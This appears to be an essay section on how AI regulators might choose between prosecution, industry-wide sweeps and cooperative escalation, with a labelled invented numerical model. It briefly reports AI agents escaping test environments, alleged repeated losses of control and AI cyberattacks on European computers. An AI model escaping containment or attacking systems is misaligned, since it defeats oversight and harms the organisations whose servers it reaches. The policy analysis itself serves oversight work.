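Most of the evidence on prosecutions, sweeps and cooperation comes from paper mills, factories and financial firms. There are far fewer AI developers, and they could cause irreparable harm. They also replace their products every few months and can withhold them from a country whose rules they dislike. Each of these differences favors some strategies over others.

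### Fewer firms to watch and fewer to deter

The small number of developers helps sweeps most, because a regulator can question all of them. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on how regulators watch banks and nuclear plants, counts 54 American nuclear plants but only three to six American companies at the frontier of AI. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. At that rate, supervising five developers would take 75 to 100 people, two to three times as many as the EU's evaluation unit had when enforcement began. The AI Office cannot yet study any of the providers it questions as closely as the Federal Reserve studies a large bank.

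When there are only a handful of AI developers, a prosecution has fewer other firms to influence. Johnson's estimate that one press release had the same effect as 210 inspections matters less when a dozen inspections would cover the leading developers. But general deterrence doesn't need a large industry. In Shimshack and Ward's study, 23 authorities regulated 217 paper mills, or about nine each, and a single fine still changed how the other mills in the state behaved.

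Cooperative escalation works better when officials deal repeatedly with the same few firms, but with so few they can't reliably test whether the strategy works. Researchers in Gujarat could compare randomly chosen groups from 960 plants. If an AI regulator gave extra advice to six developers and none to six others, and four of the advised developers and three of the others complied, officials would learn almost nothing about whether the advice helped.

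### Harm that may happen only once

A mill that discharged too much waste one month usually did limited damage, and the authority could fine it and check the next month's figures, but an AI regulator that waits for serious harm before it prosecutes may act too late. Harrington's lenient treatment of first violations and a long period of friendly advice carry the same risk. Sweeps better reduce this risk because they can find missing precautions before anything goes wrong.

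Prosecutors can bring cases over missing precautions too. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleges OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and has not done so for its latest models. If that is right, California's attorney general could sue under SB 53 without waiting for an accident.

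A heavy penalty is harder to justify when a developer took precautions but they failed. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that regulators mainly ask firms to design and run governance systems, which can reduce a risk but never remove it. If one agent escapes despite sound procedures, the developer will argue that the escape came from the risk those procedures could not remove. Exemplary prosecution is therefore better suited to a pattern of failures, such as the 80 losses of control that California alleges, than to a single accident.

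Regulators who escalate cooperatively need to be able to skip levels when the danger is serious, and the AI Act allows this. Christoph notes that if the Scientific Panel issues a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate a model without first receiving an inadequate answer to an information request.

### Cases that outlast the models

The SEC's case against Ripple lasted from December 2020 to August 2025. AI developers release new models much faster than that. In June 2026 OpenAI was holding back GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, and by mid-September it had released its newer Astra models. A developer that released a model every three months would release 18 during a case that long, and the final judgment might describe test environments that nobody had used for years.

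This weakens prosecution most as a way of explaining what the law requires. It weakens deterrence less, because other firms can react as soon as they read the complaint, as Coinbase did when it suspended trading in XRP. A judge can also issue a preliminary order before trial. Sweeps and dialogues are faster, since an information request can set a deadline of a few weeks, but they are not always fast enough. The three months between OpenAI's first disclosure and the AI Office's confirmed formal requests were about as long as the gap between those two model releases.

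A government can act faster by controlling releases than by using any of the three strategies. According to *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026, in addition to its request about GPT-5.6. Holding a release costs the developer sales immediately and needs no trial. But other developers learn little from the hold unless the government publishes what it would have accepted, and the developer can still use the model internally.

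### Firms that can stay out of a market

Unlike a mill, which must comply with local rules or close, an AI developer can delay a product in one jurisdiction and sell it everywhere else. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment.

This weakens the top of the enforcement pyramid, because a developer can withdraw the product first and let its customers blame the regulator. It also means a regulator may drive a product away without making anyone safer. An agent that escapes from a test in San Francisco can reach a European company's servers whether or not the model is sold in Europe.

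Leaving a market is expensive, though, and firms often come back. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, a way to object to personal data being used for training, and an age check. The authority had asked for specific changes that OpenAI could make in weeks, whereas a developer told to prove that a model will never escape would have no similar way to return.

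Developers have less reason to withhold a product in response to a sweep or dialogue, because answering questions burdens them less than losing a large market would. Withholding a product would also protect them less from prosecution in California than in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so their staff and testing would remain within the state's reach.

### An invented example

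A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the choice of strategy depends on the regulator's abilities. Suppose a regulator oversees 12 developers. Five comply with the rules, four are willing but unable, and three are able but unwilling. The regulator has 28 units of effort for the year. A prosecution takes 16 units, an inspection takes 2 and a dialogue takes 1.

Let c be the chance that dialogue gets an unable developer to comply, and d the chance that prosecuting one unwilling developer gets each of the other unwilling developers to comply. Let q be the chance that the regulator spots an unwilling developer during dialogue and can therefore bring a case against it. The prosecuted developer always complies afterwards, and inspections alone never get a developer to comply.

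| Strategy | What the regulator buys with 28 units | Expected violators afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplary prosecution | One case against an unwilling developer, 6 inspections | 4 + 2(1 − d) |
| Sweep | 12 inspections, 4 dialogues with the unable developers | 4(1 − c) + 3 |
| Cooperative escalation | 12 dialogues, and one case if it spots an unwilling developer | 4(1 − c) + 3 − q(1 + 2d) |

Prosecution leaves all four unable developers in violation, plus whichever of the two other unwilling developers ignore the case. The sweep helps some of the unable developers but leaves all three unwilling ones in violation. Escalation helps as many unable developers as the sweep. With probability q, it also leads to a case that ends one developer's violation directly and 2d more, on average, through deterrence.

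If c and d are both 0.5, prosecution and the sweep each leave 5 violators, while escalation leaves 5 − 2q. Escalation wins if the regulator has any chance at all of spotting an unwilling developer. Now suppose that the regulator gives poor advice, so that c is only 0.2. Escalation leaves 6.2 − 2q violators against 5 under prosecution, so it wins only if q is above 0.6. In general, escalation beats prosecution when

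q > 1 − 4c/(1 + 2d)

The table gives the expected number of violators for other values.

| Advice works (c) | Case deters each other firm (d) | Prosecution | Sweep | Escalation, q = 0.3 | Escalation, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 5.1 |

Under escalation, officials need technical knowledge both to give advice that works, which raises c, and to recognise false excuses, which raises q. If d stays at 0.5, raising c from 0.2 to 0.5 and q from 0.3 to 0.9 cuts the number of violators from 5.6 to 3.2. Under prosecution, even perfect deterrence would only cut the number from 5 to 4, because the developers who are unable to comply still wouldn't know what to do.

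Prosecution looks better when the regulator knows little only because the example assumes the regulator has already found an unwilling developer to sue. That assumption is reasonable after a public scandal. Without one, the regulator needs the same judgement to choose a defendant as it does in dialogue. If it chose correctly only 30% of the time, and a case against the wrong developer changed nothing, prosecution would leave 6.4 violators, more than any result in the table.

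Expertise cannot raise c much when nobody has a solution. For a duty such as measuring catastrophic risk, c may be close to zero even for an excellent regulator. No strategy in the example then helps the unable developers, and the regulator has to decide whether to let them continue the dangerous activity.

The cost of a case matters as much as its deterrent effect. A suit over a missing document should be far cheaper than one over inadequate safeguards. If it cost 4 units instead of 16, the regulator could afford the case, dialogues with all 12 developers and 6 inspections. With c at 0.2 and d at 0.5, the expected number of violators would then fall to 4.2 if the regulator knew of an offender to sue. But other developers might respond only by publishing the same document, in which case d would be high for paperwork and low for everything else.

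The example also counts every violator equally. A real regulator might tolerate poor records at five small developers if that let it stop one developer from testing dangerous agents on a network connected to the internet.

### How a sweep can improve the next year's decisions

The sweep never beats escalation in this example, because both help developers that are unable to comply equally and only escalation can lead to a prosecution. But the example covers a single year and leaves out the value of what the regulator learns from 12 inspections.

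The answers to a sweep help officials recognise false excuses the following year, which raises q. If a developer then says it cannot store its agents' logs, officials can point to software that its competitors use. A developer that adopts the software was probably unable to comply before, while one that gives another excuse is probably unwilling.

The AI Office has started collecting information of this kind. According to Constantin, Virkkunen said the office's first requests covered, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot escape.

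The next table extends the invented example to two years, with c at 0.2 and d at 0.5. The regulator has a 30% chance of spotting an unwilling developer, rising to 90% in the year after a sweep. Developers that comply keep complying, and dialogue has the same chance of working in both years.

| First year | Second year | Violators after one year | Violators after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution of a known offender | Escalation | 5.0 | 3.9 |
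| Prosecution with a 30% chance of choosing an unwilling developer | Escalation | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Escalation | Escalation | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Sweep | Escalation | 6.2 | 3.8 |

Sweeping first leaves the fewest violators after two years, but only by a narrow margin, and it leaves more during the first year than suing a known offender does. If a catastrophe could happen in that year, the regulator may prefer to sue. When no offender is obvious, sweeping first is clearly better. Its two-year advantage also depends on how much the regulator learns from the sweep. If the chance of spotting an unwilling developer rose only to 50%, sweeping first would leave 4.6 violators after two years, slightly more than using escalation twice.

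A sensible regulator would mix the strategies more than the table allows. Officials could start with dialogue, then use whatever they save on litigation for a partial sweep. If dialogue doesn't reveal an unwilling developer, the 16 units set aside for a case would be enough for eight inspections.

Different enforcers can also carry out different parts of a strategy at the same time. California sued the obvious defendant after the Hugging Face attack. *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) reports that in September Attorney General Bonta called the scrutiny of OpenAI and Anthropic "all hands on deck". His office has eight posts for SB 53, so focusing on two companies leaves few staff for the rest of the industry, while the AI Office has been sending questions to dozens of providers. In the example, if one enforcer brought a case against a known offender while another held dialogues with the unable developers,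 4.2 violators would remain after one year. The AI Office has to protect business secrets, so it may be unable to share developers' answers with California, but it could publish which safeguards most developers already use.

### What AI governance researchers propose

Researchers mostly want regulators to gather information first and keep penalties in reserve. They disagree about how much power the people gathering it should have and how long regulators should wait.

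In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes that governments supervise developers much as they supervise banks. By law, a company would have to accept supervision before it could, for example, train a model above a certain computing threshold. Supervisors could read internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings. They would begin by giving informal guidance and spreading good safety practices among developers. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence.

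In the invented example, this would raise both c and q, because supervisors would learn which safeguards work and would see what a company does as well as what it says. Wills acknowledges several risks. Companies can pay much higher salaries than governments, which may make supervisors too deferential. Broad discretion can lead to arbitrary decisions and leave companies unsure how to comply. Supervisors may drift into issues that other agencies handle better, and the secrets they collect may attract hackers. Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, adds that supervisors sometimes have real power with limited accountability, but finds that they often use it effectively.

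Deference is the most serious of these risks for cooperative escalation, because a supervisor who has come to share a company's outlook will rarely conclude that the company is unwilling to comply. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* relays Wills's remedies, which include moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, making them wait several years before working for a company they supervised, and examining the same issue at several companies at once. The last remedy is a small sweep, and it would let officials notice when one company's explanations differ from the others'.

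The same essay concedes that AI has no agreed measure of safety comparable to the estimated frequency of core damage at a nuclear plant. It argues that this makes flexible supervision more attractive, since rigid rules would fix the wrong measure. This is only partly convincing because, although a flexible supervisor can change its questions as the science improves, without an agreed measure it will struggle to explain to a developer or a court why it moved from advice to punishment.

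*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) addresses that problem by changing the requirements over time. It recommends starting with broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier AI systems be safe and secure. Regulators would oversee developers closely, quickly build up expertise, and probably move towards specific rules later. This suits a regulator that does not yet know which tests are adequate, but early prosecutions would rest on the vaguest version of the law.

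Early guidance can also make later penalties harder to impose. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that regulators' enforcement policies often state or imply that a firm that followed the guidance only has to correct its future conduct. A developer that causes harm by following mistaken guidance may therefore escape a fine. The regulator can reduce this risk by giving its guidance an expiry date and reviewing it after each serious incident.

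Another dispute is whether the same organization should both advise companies and punish them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on UK regulation, reports that some people want the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to become the regulator. Others fear that companies would then stop working with it openly on safety research. The paper suggests that the best option might be to keep the institute separate and have it provide expertise to an independent regulator.

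A separate adviser should raise c, since a developer needn't fear a fine for admitting that its tests don't work. But if the adviser keeps everything confidential, the regulator won't learn which developers are unwilling, and q will fall. As a compromise, the adviser could share its general findings freely, but share a company's own information only when it sees a serious danger or deliberate deception. Developers should know about those exceptions before they start talking to the adviser.

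Christoph proposes a more immediate sequence for the AI Office, using powers it already has. The office would request information from every signatory of the Code of Practice, then seek binding commitments through structured dialogue before turning to fines. Asking everyone early would expose gaps before they "harden into accepted practice." The law also lets the office hold a structured dialogue before it requests information, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. Christoph worries most that dialogue will produce vague assurances, from which developers would conclude that the office wants to avoid confrontation.

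Requests to everyone can also fail by producing only symbolic documentation. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, warns that compliance can take this form if regulators ignore whether organisations have the capacity to improve. It recommends less exhaustive reporting and more accountability for decision-makers. It also finds that companies often change their behaviour when they merely expect regulation, so publishing the date of the next round of questions could have some effect before the office sends them.

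The open letter that Uuk summarises calls for faster escalation because new models can carry out dangerous cyberattacks and AI systems have attacked European computers. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed. Together, these concerns support enforcing some duties sooner than others. A regulator can quickly penalise a developer that withholds records or leaves dangerous agents connected to the internet, because it is unlikely to regret either penalty when the science improves. It has more reason to wait before making a particular method of measuring catastrophic risk compulsory.
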